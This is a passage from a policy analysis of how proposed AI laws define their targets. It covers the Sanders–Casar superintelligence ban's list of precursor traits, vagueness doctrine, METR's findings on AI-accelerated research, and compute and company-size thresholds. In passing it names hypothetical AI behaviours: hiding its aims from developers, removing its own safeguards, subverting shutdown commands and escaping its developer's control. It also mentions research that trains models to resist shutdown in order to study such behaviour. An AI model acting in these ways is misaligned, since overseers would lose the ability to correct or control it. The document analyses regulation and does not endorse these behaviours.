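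Under the later wording, a cautious lawyer would refuse to approve a new general-purpose frontier model and would worry about slightly older ones. Under the earlier wording, the same lawyer might also refuse a project that adapted a strong open model. Neither version should trouble a team building a narrow system, such as one that predicts protein shapes, even if it far outperforms any biologist at that task. This fits Casar's description of the bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports his assurance that it would not pause all AI systems and his hope that the technology will bring "medical breakthroughs".

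### Traits

The bill's third approach covers much less capable systems. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. The table gives the five that Schlangen and Roll Call describe, with hypothetical examples of what each might cover.

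| Trait | The danger | Ordinary work that a literal reading could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development | A model that designs its successors without human help | Coding assistants for AI researchers |
| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | An agent that breaks into a hospital's network | Tools that find security flaws so that owners can fix them |
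| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A model that guides a beginner through making a pathogen | Biology models for vaccine research |
| Deceiving humans | A model that hides its aims from its developers | A poker program that bluffs; a model that scientists train to lie so they can test lie detectors |
| Modifying its own functions | A system that removes its own safeguards | Software that adjusts its settings as people use it |

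The remaining trait may well be resistance to shutdown. On 3 September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described the ban in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* as covering systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands".

A court could read "could lead to" in several ways. It might treat the phrase as an explanation of why the traits are on the list, which would make the poker program unlawful because it deceives people. It might treat the phrase as a filter, so that deception counts only in a system where it could actually contribute to superintelligence, which would make the poker program lawful. Or it might treat the list as a set of examples, so that unlisted characteristics, such as a good long-term memory, count as well. The filter seems the most sensible reading, but it would bring back the forecasting problem of the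 outcome test, because someone would have to judge what a small system might contribute to a future one.

If any one trait on a list is enough to make a system illegal, each added trait also increases the legal risk. Suppose a lawyer thinks a court is 5 per cent likely to find any given one of six listed traits in a project, and that these risks are independent. The chance that the court would find at least one is about 26 per cent. The lawyer might therefore reject the project even if each risk would be acceptable on its own.

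A definition based on traits can cover projects far from the frontier, because small models can also deceive people or alter their own settings. Some of the projects most at risk are meant to reduce danger. Researchers often deliberately train a model to have a bad trait and then test whether they can detect or remove it, as the university group in the opening case planned to do.

### Who would be breaking the law

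The four verbs spread the legal risk beyond the people who train models. "Possess" could apply to a student who downloaded a model and never ran it, or to an independent tester who kept a copy. "Fund" could apply to a charity that gives research grants. A funder can easily choose another proposal, so it loses almost nothing by avoiding a project that looks legally doubtful. "Fund" may therefore discourage more academic work than the other verbs. For superintelligence itself, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also lists acquiring and distributing as prohibited acts, which would matter to websites that host models for download.

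"Deploy" covers internal as well as external use. If it covered only external use, a company could keep a dangerous model off the market and use it to build a more dangerous one.

According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The recklessness standard gives some protection to people who had no idea their system had a forbidden trait, but less to someone who tested for the trait and recorded the result. A safety group that set out to produce resistance to shutdown could hardly claim not to have noticed it. American criminal law usually also requires that the risk was unjustifiable, so the group would have to argue that its precautions justified the risk, and its lawyer couldn't be sure a court would agree. The standard could also discourage testing, because a developer that never looks for deception has fewer records showing that it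 knew of the risk. Deliberately refusing to look can count as recklessness too, but that is harder to prove.

Tom's Guide reports that prison sentences could apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals". If "unaffiliated" means not working for an AI company, a junior engineer at a large developer would be at less risk of prison than a professor running a small project. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. These provisions suggest that the drafters expected individual offenders to be either executives or people working outside any company, and gave less thought to universities.

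Neither of the sponsors' September summaries mentions an exemption for research. A summary can leave one out, but lawyers advising clients who could face prison would want to see it in the statute. The new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", which implies that somebody would have to study systems that have them. The department might do this itself or authorise others to.

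### The research clause and today's systems

The first trait on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. It can be tested against unusually detailed evidence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining whether Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the reviewers studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

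*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's combined benchmark index gave 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing hadn't caused the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

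Whether AI has "greatly" accelerated progress may depend on where in METR's range the true figure falls. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, AI contributed 0.8. Applying the same share to METR's range gives an AI contribution of between 0.24 and 1.6 times the old pace. Most people would call the top of that range a great acceleration, since AI alone more than doubled the old pace, but the increase of about a quarter at the bottom is more debatable. Anthropic's researchers already had AI assistants in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would probably give larger numbers.

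The evidence has important gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity doesn't translate directly into a company's progress.

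"Automate" is harder to apply than "greatly accelerate". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and used the models mostly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". Today's systems probably fall outside the clause if it means automating the whole research process, but if automating some of the tasks is enough, it covers them and much older software that searches for good model designs.

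The sponsors' statements support both readings. In their 23 September release, they warn that models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Schlangen cites this to argue that the bill would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories have already built. He also notes that they attribute another listed trait, hacking, to current models. But in the same release, Casar describes the danger as AI developing new AI "instead of humans", which suggests he meant full automation. American courts generally give a press release little weight beside the text of a statute, so neither remark would settle the question.

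Schlangen's conclusion is probably right about the most capable models. It doesn't depend on the disputed meaning of "automate", because a company whose AI had roughly doubled its pace would struggle to deny that the AI had greatly accelerated research. Tom's Guide says the bill "wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot", which is compatible with his view, since the bill could ban the leading models and still allow a simple customer-service bot. But his argument is less damaging to the bill than the headline suggests. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, so stopping some current systems was part of the plan.

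The evidence also doesn't match the clause, because METR measured the pace of a whole company and the clause is about the capacity of a system. The same model might double the speed of a laboratory with thousands of advanced chips but do little for a small firm that couldn't run the experiments the model suggested. The small firm's lawyer would still have to worry, because a system can have a capacity that its owner never uses.

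Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human involvement, would be a narrower target. Casar has said that the bill is aimed at it, Common Dreams reports, but according to Schlangen the bill uses the term only once and does not define it. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the new Congress. If that bill used the strict meaning, METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic's current practice would remain lawful, because people still direct the work. Adding "greatly accelerate", as the existing bill does, would probably make that practice unlawful.

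### Three projects

The law is easiest to apply to a frontier training run. Suppose a company's current model already speeds up its research and can break into computers, and the company plans to train a stronger one. It can't know exactly what the new model will be able to do, but it has good reason to expect at least the same abilities. Starting the run would look at least reckless. The separate pause on advanced AI would probably stop the run anyway, and after the pause the company would need to submit a plan before starting development. The company may lose a very valuable product, but the sponsors mean to prevent the development of such models, so the loss counts as over-deterrence only if they are wrong about the danger.

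The university group's study of resistance to shutdown is a harder case. Nobody would say that a small open model exceeds humans in most domains or could disempower humanity, so the project should be lawful under the outcome and capability definitions of 23 September. But the precursor clause might still prohibit it. If the list includes resistance to shutdown, the group would be deliberately developing a listed trait. Even if it doesn't, the model might deceive its testers by pretending to comply. The group could argue that a small model in a closed laboratory couldn't lead to superintelligence, but this would help only if the court reads the words about leading to superintelligence as limiting what the clause covers. The principal researcher might also be an "unaffiliated individual".

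I would expect most university lawyers to refuse.

The group might be allowed to observe a commercial model over the internet, since the company running it would be the one possessing and deploying it. But the group couldn't then alter the model's training, which was the point of the experiment, and the company might have withdrawn the model because of the same clause.

Suppose a startup builds a coding agent by renting a large developer's model and adding software that lets it write, run and repair programs. The agent can find security flaws, edit its own instructions and help customers who do AI research, so it arguably has three of the listed traits. A lawyer might suggest removing the self-editing feature and blocking attempts to write hacking tools. Forbidding AI researchers to use the product wouldn't help much, because the clause concerns what the system can do, not who buys it. Even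 after all these changes, the startup could lose its supplier if the underlying model became unlawful. An agent that only turned questions into database searches would carry much less legal risk, so a cautious firm might build that instead.

### Why drafters choose broad words

Precise definitions are easier to evade than broad ones. If a statute banned models that could complete 60 per cent of a standard set of AI research tasks, a developer could train its model to score 59, or divide the work between two models that each scored 40. A broad phrase such as "greatly accelerate" lets a court consider what the developer has actually built. Broad definitions do deter some harmless work, but a narrow rule that the largest companies could avoid would do little to protect the public.

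Drafters can also leave details to a regulator. The bill would create a department with a scientific advisory board, which could publish examples of permitted research and update them as the technology changed. American courts generally won't let the government convict someone for conduct that the responsible officials had told them was lawful, so a written answer from the department could reassure the university's lawyers. But preparing this guidance would take time, and the prohibitions might apply before the department was ready to answer questions.

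The sponsors favor broad wording mainly because they want to stop development before anyone builds a superintelligence. A ban that took effect only once a system could disempower humanity might come too late, so the forbidden traits have to appear earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates both the appeal and the drawback of this approach. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outcome test would have allowed those models, while a trait test based on acceleration might have forbidden them. Supporters of the bill would say that an early warning is supposed to arrive while the risk is still low.

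The review also shows how hard such a threshold is to apply. METR had extensive private data and reached its view months later, but could say only that a crossing was plausible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A university lawyer would have to apply similar wording without such data and under threat of prison.

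### Whether a court would strike the law down

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which US courts derive from the constitutional guarantee of due process, a criminal law is invalid if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required contractors to pay the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", because neither term had a settled meaning. The terms "human performance" and "most domains" similarly lack settled meanings.

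*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is closer to the "could lead to" problem. The Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and decide how much risk was too much. The Court added that it did not doubt that laws applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did are constitutional. A prosecutor could therefore defend the list of traits by pointing to the abilities of a real system. A ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence would be more vulnerable, because judges would have to imagine a chain of future inventions.

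Several other rules favour the government. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court said that economic regulation faces a less strict test, partly because businesses can study the law in advance and ask officials what it means. It also said that requiring proof of the defendant's state of mind can reduce vagueness, so the recklessness standard would help the government. People whose conduct is clearly forbidden generally can't object that the law is unclear for others, so a frontier company whose model hacked into computers would have a weaker case than the university. But the Court tolerates less vagueness in criminal laws than in civil ones, and even less in laws that threaten free speech. Researchers might argue that the ban threatens free speech if it prevented them from publishing code.

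Courts can also narrow a vague law instead of striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a vague fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks. A court might similarly limit the precursor clause to systems near the frontier, which would remove much of the over-deterrence. Judges would most likely uphold the core of the ban and limit how far it extends beyond that.

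That could take many years, as the clause in *Johnson* had been law for almost three decades when the Court rejected it. Researchers can sometimes sue before anyone prosecutes them if they show a credible threat of enforcement, but a group that drops its project without suing brings no case for a court to decide. The vagueness doctrine also doesn't apply to a law that is clear but too broad. If Congress plainly banned every model that had ever deceived a person, the poker program would be unlawful and vagueness would be no defence.

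### Two other definitions

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, also defines superintelligence, partly by the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, according to Legisletter. But it uses the term mainly to specify what officials should investigate. The testing programme would assess whether systems might reach superintelligence or escape human control, and develop options for Congress that could include nationalisation. The bill's fines depend on a computing threshold, not on that definition. An imprecise definition therefore does much less harm there than in the Sanders–Casar bill, because university researchers don't have to interpret it to avoid prison.

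In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drew up. It aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Private members' bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. If this bill passed, careful drafting would matter even more than in the United States, since British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. They could interpret the Act narrowly or declare it incompatible with the human-rights rule that criminal offences must be clear, but it would stay in force until Parliament changed it.

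## Compute thresholds and other ways to draw the line

The fines in S. 2938 depend on how much compute was used to train a system, so a lawyer can advise on them without predicting what a court will think the system might do. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's rules for the largest models start from the same measurement. Using compute removes much of the vagueness that makes people overcautious, but it is only a rough guide to the danger lawmakers want to regulate.

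### How to count the operations

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The usual estimate of the computing needed is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six.

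A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. One with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta published models of roughly these sizes in 2024. The smaller one falls below 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The larger one is at almost four times that threshold but well under the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53 and S. 2938.

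The Sanders–Casar bill also contains a compute threshold, although its permanent ban depends on what a system can do. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the official section-by-section summary defines the "advanced" systems subject to the pause as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would begin immediately. After it ended, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the new department.

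Developers choose the number of parameters and training tokens before they start training, so they can tell whether a planned run will cross a compute threshold. They can also stay under it on purpose. A 70-billion-parameter model could train on almost 24 trillion tokens before it reached 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Most people cannot afford a training run anywhere near either threshold. An advanced chip of the kind many developers used in 2024 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If it rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million and a run of 10²⁶ about $140 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. Few university groups could pay for either. A group that trains its own small model can be sure it is exempt, so even a very large penalty deters little of its lawful work.

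The count is harder for some newer models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if N is 37 billion and 6 × 10²⁵ if N is 671 billion. The lower figure is right because unused parameters add no operations, but a lawyer who used the advertised size would wrongly place the model at six times the EU's threshold.

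### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the computing used to train published models, had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. Far fewer had passed 10²⁶ by then, although Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 3 did so in February 2025.

Two 2025 forecasts suggest that both groups will grow quickly. Epoch's *How Many AI Models Will Exceed Compute Thresholds?* projected about 10 models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gave 90 per cent ranges of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ for the end of 2028. These numbers are rough because several leading companies no longer publish how much computing they use, so Epoch has to infer it from hardware, spending and performance.

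The complaint about small firms depends more on the number of developers than on the number of models. Epoch's 2025 count averages about two and a half models per developer. At that ratio, 200 models above 10²⁶ would come from about 80 developers, though the biggest companies will probably account for a larger share of the models. A rule that covers only a few companies today could cover many more by the end of the decade without any change to its text, unless it also takes company size into account.

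### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the saving multiplies by r each year, the time needed for a tenfold saving is

t = ln(10) / ln(r).

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it takes about 2.1 years to fall tenfold, or about 1.3 years if it falls sixfold each year. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so an ability that then required 10²⁶ operations would require only 10²⁵ by early 2028 at the slower rate, or by the spring of 2027 at the faster one. The law would not cover new developers who reached that ability with 10²⁵ operations.

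The slower rate is close to the main estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The 95 per cent interval was 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold saving would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that many of the gains appear only at large scale. If so, small developers catch up more slowly than the average suggests. But the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic may mean that estimates based on older models now understate the pace of progress.

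Epoch has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models that are ordinary for their time. The compute needed to build a dangerous model may also fall below the threshold.

Raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow makes the second problem worse. Suppose a legislature multiplies a threshold of 10²⁶ operations by four each year, so that it covers only the largest runs. After two years the threshold is 1.6 × 10²⁷. If algorithms have improved threefold each year, an ability that first required 10²⁶ operations now requires about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the threshold is more than 140 times too high to cover a model with that ability.

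The 10²⁵ line in the Sanders–Casar pause would stop a company from training another model on the scale of Meta's 2024 system. The new model could be far more capable than the original, because if training efficiency triples each year, the same 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would accomplish as much in December 2026 as about 5 × 10²⁶ did in July 2024. Stopping it is therefore less clearly over-deterrence than it would be if the new model only matched the original, which anyone can already download. Roll Call reported Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI, and this is accurate because most companies train nothing near that size.

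### What the count leaves out

A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the computation a model does after training. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, popularised models that reason at length before they answer, and users can often get better answers by paying for more reasoning. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, Epoch, 2023) estimated that developers could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for each answer. On that estimate, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations could match one trained with nearly 10²⁶ on some tasks. The extra cost per answer would discourage a business with millions of customers, but someone who needed only one answer, such as a working design for a weapon, might pay it.

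Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, leaves an even bigger gap. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples that came mostly from its reasoning model, R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the training went through them twice, a model with 32 billion parameters would have needed about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations beyond its original training, less than one six-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The EU also counts the computing used to generate training data, but that adds little for a dataset of this size. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost over $5 million, but DeepSeek's small models would have cost far less than that.

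The rule on modification is the most important part of a compute threshold for the university group that wants to retrain an open model to resist shutdown. The original developer has already used the 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and the group may add very few by comparison. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 2.4 billion tokens, for example, takes about 10²¹ operations.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, twice what the entire 70-billion-parameter model needed. No ordinary academic project would use anywhere near that much. SB 1047 used an absolute figure and would have covered modified versions if the modification took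 at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Under SB 53, the test is whether the developer itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold.

The U.S. House draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is less reassuring. Like the FRONTIER Act, it counts the original training run along with later modifications, and it defines a frontier developer partly as an entity that "has trained" a model above 10²⁶ operations. A group that spent 10²¹ operations modifying a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have contributed one part in 200,000. A judge would probably say that the group had adapted a frontier model, not trained one, but nothing in the draft settles the question. The description of the Sanders–Casar pause raises the same doubt, since a system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations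 still fits it after a university has altered the system. A cautious group could avoid the question by choosing the 70-billion-parameter model, but it would then be studying something less like the systems people worry about.

Specialised biology models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of genetic code, which works out to 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations under the formula. Later that year, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses don't infect people and could help doctors treat resistant infections, but applying a similar method to human viruses would be alarming.

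President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Evo 2 meets neither condition of the June House draft, which would cover only models above 10²⁶ operations that are designed for "generality of output". A low threshold for biological models would close this gap, but it would also cover many more academic groups, which build a large share of these models.

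### A rough filter and what happens after it

A compute threshold can err by covering harmless models or by missing dangerous ones. The harm from the first error depends heavily on what the law does to models above the threshold. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, of which 20 are dangerous, and the threshold covers 40 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones. Whatever the law does to those 40, the threshold has covered 25 harmless models and missed 5 dangerous ones. If the law requires only a notice and some tests, at $100,000 per model, covering the harmless models costs $2.5 million. If it halts development and each harmless model was worth $50 million, the cost is $1.25 billion.

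The EU AI Act and the Sanders–Casar pause use the same training compute threshold, 10²⁵ operations, for different purposes. Above it, the EU requires a company to notify the Commission, evaluate its model and reduce serious risks, while the American bill would stop the work. The EU also lets the company argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its abilities and number of users. Even if a compute threshold is tolerable for deciding which companies to question, it may be far too crude for deciding which to shut down.

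In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the main case for using compute to decide which developers to question. They argue that compute tends to rise with a model's abilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can check it. No other measure available at the time had all these advantages. But they also call compute an imperfect proxy and say regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute as an initial filter and argues that it can't replace thresholds based on a model's capabilities or estimated risk.

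Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued the opposite in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changeable to support a fixed number. Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperformed Falcon 180B, released about seven months earlier, with less than a twentieth of the parameters and, by the 6ND formula, about a fifth of the training compute. She also objected that the government had based the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order on a guess about future danger, since no model in use had reached it. If governments insisted on thresholds, she wanted those thresholds to change with the technology and to combine compute with other measures of risk.

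Later events have supported much of what Hooker said about the trend. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek built R1 by giving DeepSeek-V3, which had taken 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a comparatively small amount of further training. The total was almost certainly below the EU's line and about a thirtieth of California's. Epoch also estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more effort into improving the model after its initial training.

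Her objection that the category above 10²⁶ was empty held for only months, since Grok 3 crossed the line in February 2025. R1 does not refute the case for a filter either. It shows that a rival can match a leading model's abilities cheaply a few months later, but as far as outsiders can tell, the companies that reach new abilities first are still among those with the most computing. A compute line therefore still covers most of the relevant companies if the law is meant to give officials early notice of new dangers. It is less suited to keeping a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, because it starts to fail as soon as others learn to reproduce that ability at lower cost.

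Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue more broadly that general-purpose models have so many uses that the only features they share are technical ones, such as compute and size. Lawmakers like these features because they are easy to define, but they reveal little about the harm from any particular use, and the resulting rules cover many uses without addressing any in depth. Wang and Barocas would regulate uses and their effects and keep technical proxies to a minimum. A hospital that used a model for diagnosis would then face the main duties, and a researcher studying the same model might face none. This would suit academics well, but it offers little protection against a system that causes harm inside a developer's laboratory before anyone puts it to use.

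### Testing what a model can do

A law could apply to any model that passes a test of dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through the steps of making a pathogen, rather than use compute as a proxy. It would cover efficient small models and specialised biology models, and exempt large harmless ones. Developers would know what to measure from a published test with a passing score, which they would not from the Sanders–Casar sponsors' phrase "exceeds human performance".

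However, test results depend on how hard the testers try. Wang and Barocas explain that prompting, fine-tuning and other changes after training can make the same model behave very differently, and that high scores on general tests don't reliably predict performance on real tasks. A developer whose model scored 55 against a limit of 60 would have to worry that an official with better prompts might get 65. That uncertainty would again lead cautious developers to stop well short of what the law allows.

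A developer can also calculate 6ND before buying any computing, but has to train at least part of a model before testing it. If the law applies to every model above some level of danger, each university group must show that its own model is below that level. Proper testing of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons requires specialists and secure handling of the results, which could cost more than a small project itself. Using compute to decide who must test removes that burden from most academics, so defenders of thresholds see the two methods as complementary. However, small, capable models then never get tested.

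### Measuring the company

An entity-based threshold depends on the developer rather than the model. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, proposed one in *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Companies that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research and development would have to publish their approach to frontier risks. A separate duty to publish a document describing how a model should behave would depend on how many monthly users the model has.

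Ball tests the idea on two companies. Character.AI makes companion chatbots with a large audience but probably spends too little on research to pose frontier risks, so it would have to explain only how its chatbots should behave. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily and intends to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence. It would have to publish its safety approach, but not a guide to product behavior, because it has no public product. A threshold based on sales or users would miss Safe Superintelligence during the years when it might be most dangerous.

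Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan had already argued, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), that many of the risks come from how a company operates, including its security and its internal use of AI, rather than from the features of any one model. Better algorithms also weaken a rule based on a company's spending more slowly than one based on compute, because a company that needs less computing for one model usually spends the savings on another. But spending is harder to define than compute. For instance, a chip designer that runs an AI laboratory would have to decide how much of its budget counts as AI research.

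Revenue is easier to audit, but making it a condition for every duty has unexpected results. The U.S. House of Representatives draft of June 2026 would cover a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous year. A laboratory with billions from investors and no sales would be exempt, however large its training run. A major research university could meet the revenue condition, because tuition, grants and hospital income easily exceed $50 million, and only the compute part of the definition could then keep it exempt. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, uses the compute test for basic duties and uses spending and revenue to assign extra ones. A laboratory without sales would therefore still have the basic duties if it met the compute test.

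Anthropic's proposal combines these methods. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the company has given members of Congress a draft bill based on a framework it published in June. The framework would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. It would therefore cover such a developer with no revenue and $1.2 billion in research spending, but not one with $300 million in revenue and $900 million in research spending.

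The draft also limits what happens to a developer once the rules apply. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. These limits reduce the burden on a harmless company that the rules cover by mistake. The rule would cover Anthropic itself, though a company of its size can meet duties that a newer rival would struggle with.

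Adding a condition to a rule with "and" exempts more developers, both harmless and dangerous, while adding one with "or" covers more of both. The table applies this to three developers who are hard to classify.

| Rule | University that adapts a very large open model | Well-funded laboratory with no product | Small developer with an efficient, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ operations, with the one-third guideline | Spared in almost every case | Covered once it supplies the model in the EU | Missed, unless the Commission designates the model |
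| SB 53: 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Spared | Covered for the basic duties only | Missed |
| June House draft: 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue | Unclear | Missed | Missed |
| Ball's proposal: spending on AI research | Spared, unless the university itself spends on that scale | Covered | Missed |
| Anthropic's framework: a very large model, and $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Spared | Covered if it passes the spending figure | Missed |
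| Capability test for every model | Must test its model | Covered | Covered, if the test works |

Only the capability test and the EU's power of designation can cover the small developer in the last column. That developer is also likely to be unable to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit won't substitute for regulation. Supporters of the company-size rules can reply that such developers mostly reproduce abilities that larger ones reached first, which gives officials some time to prepare.

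### Who can move the line

Any compute threshold goes out of date, so most of these laws include a way to change it. The EU Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The text of S. 2938 allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a new definition by rule, and according to Congress Docket's summary, Congress would have to approve it. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a two-year delay in Congress would leave the threshold nine times too high.

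An agency that can change the threshold on its own can act faster, but developers then have to guess where the threshold will be when they finish a project. A startup planning a training run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations might shrink it in case the agency lowers a 10²⁶ threshold halfway through. The agency could avoid this by announcing changes a year ahead and exempting runs already under way.

Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, a manageable number for a regulator. But developers often keep the size of their largest runs secret, so a smaller company might not know whether it was covered. The threshold would also rise as the largest runs grew, so older models that are dangerous would no longer be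 scrutinized.

Heim and Koessler discuss another alternative, effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. If methods become nine times as efficient, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations counts as 1.8 × 10²⁶ and crosses California's threshold. To apply this measure, a regulator would need to know how efficient each company's private methods are, and companies guard that information closely.

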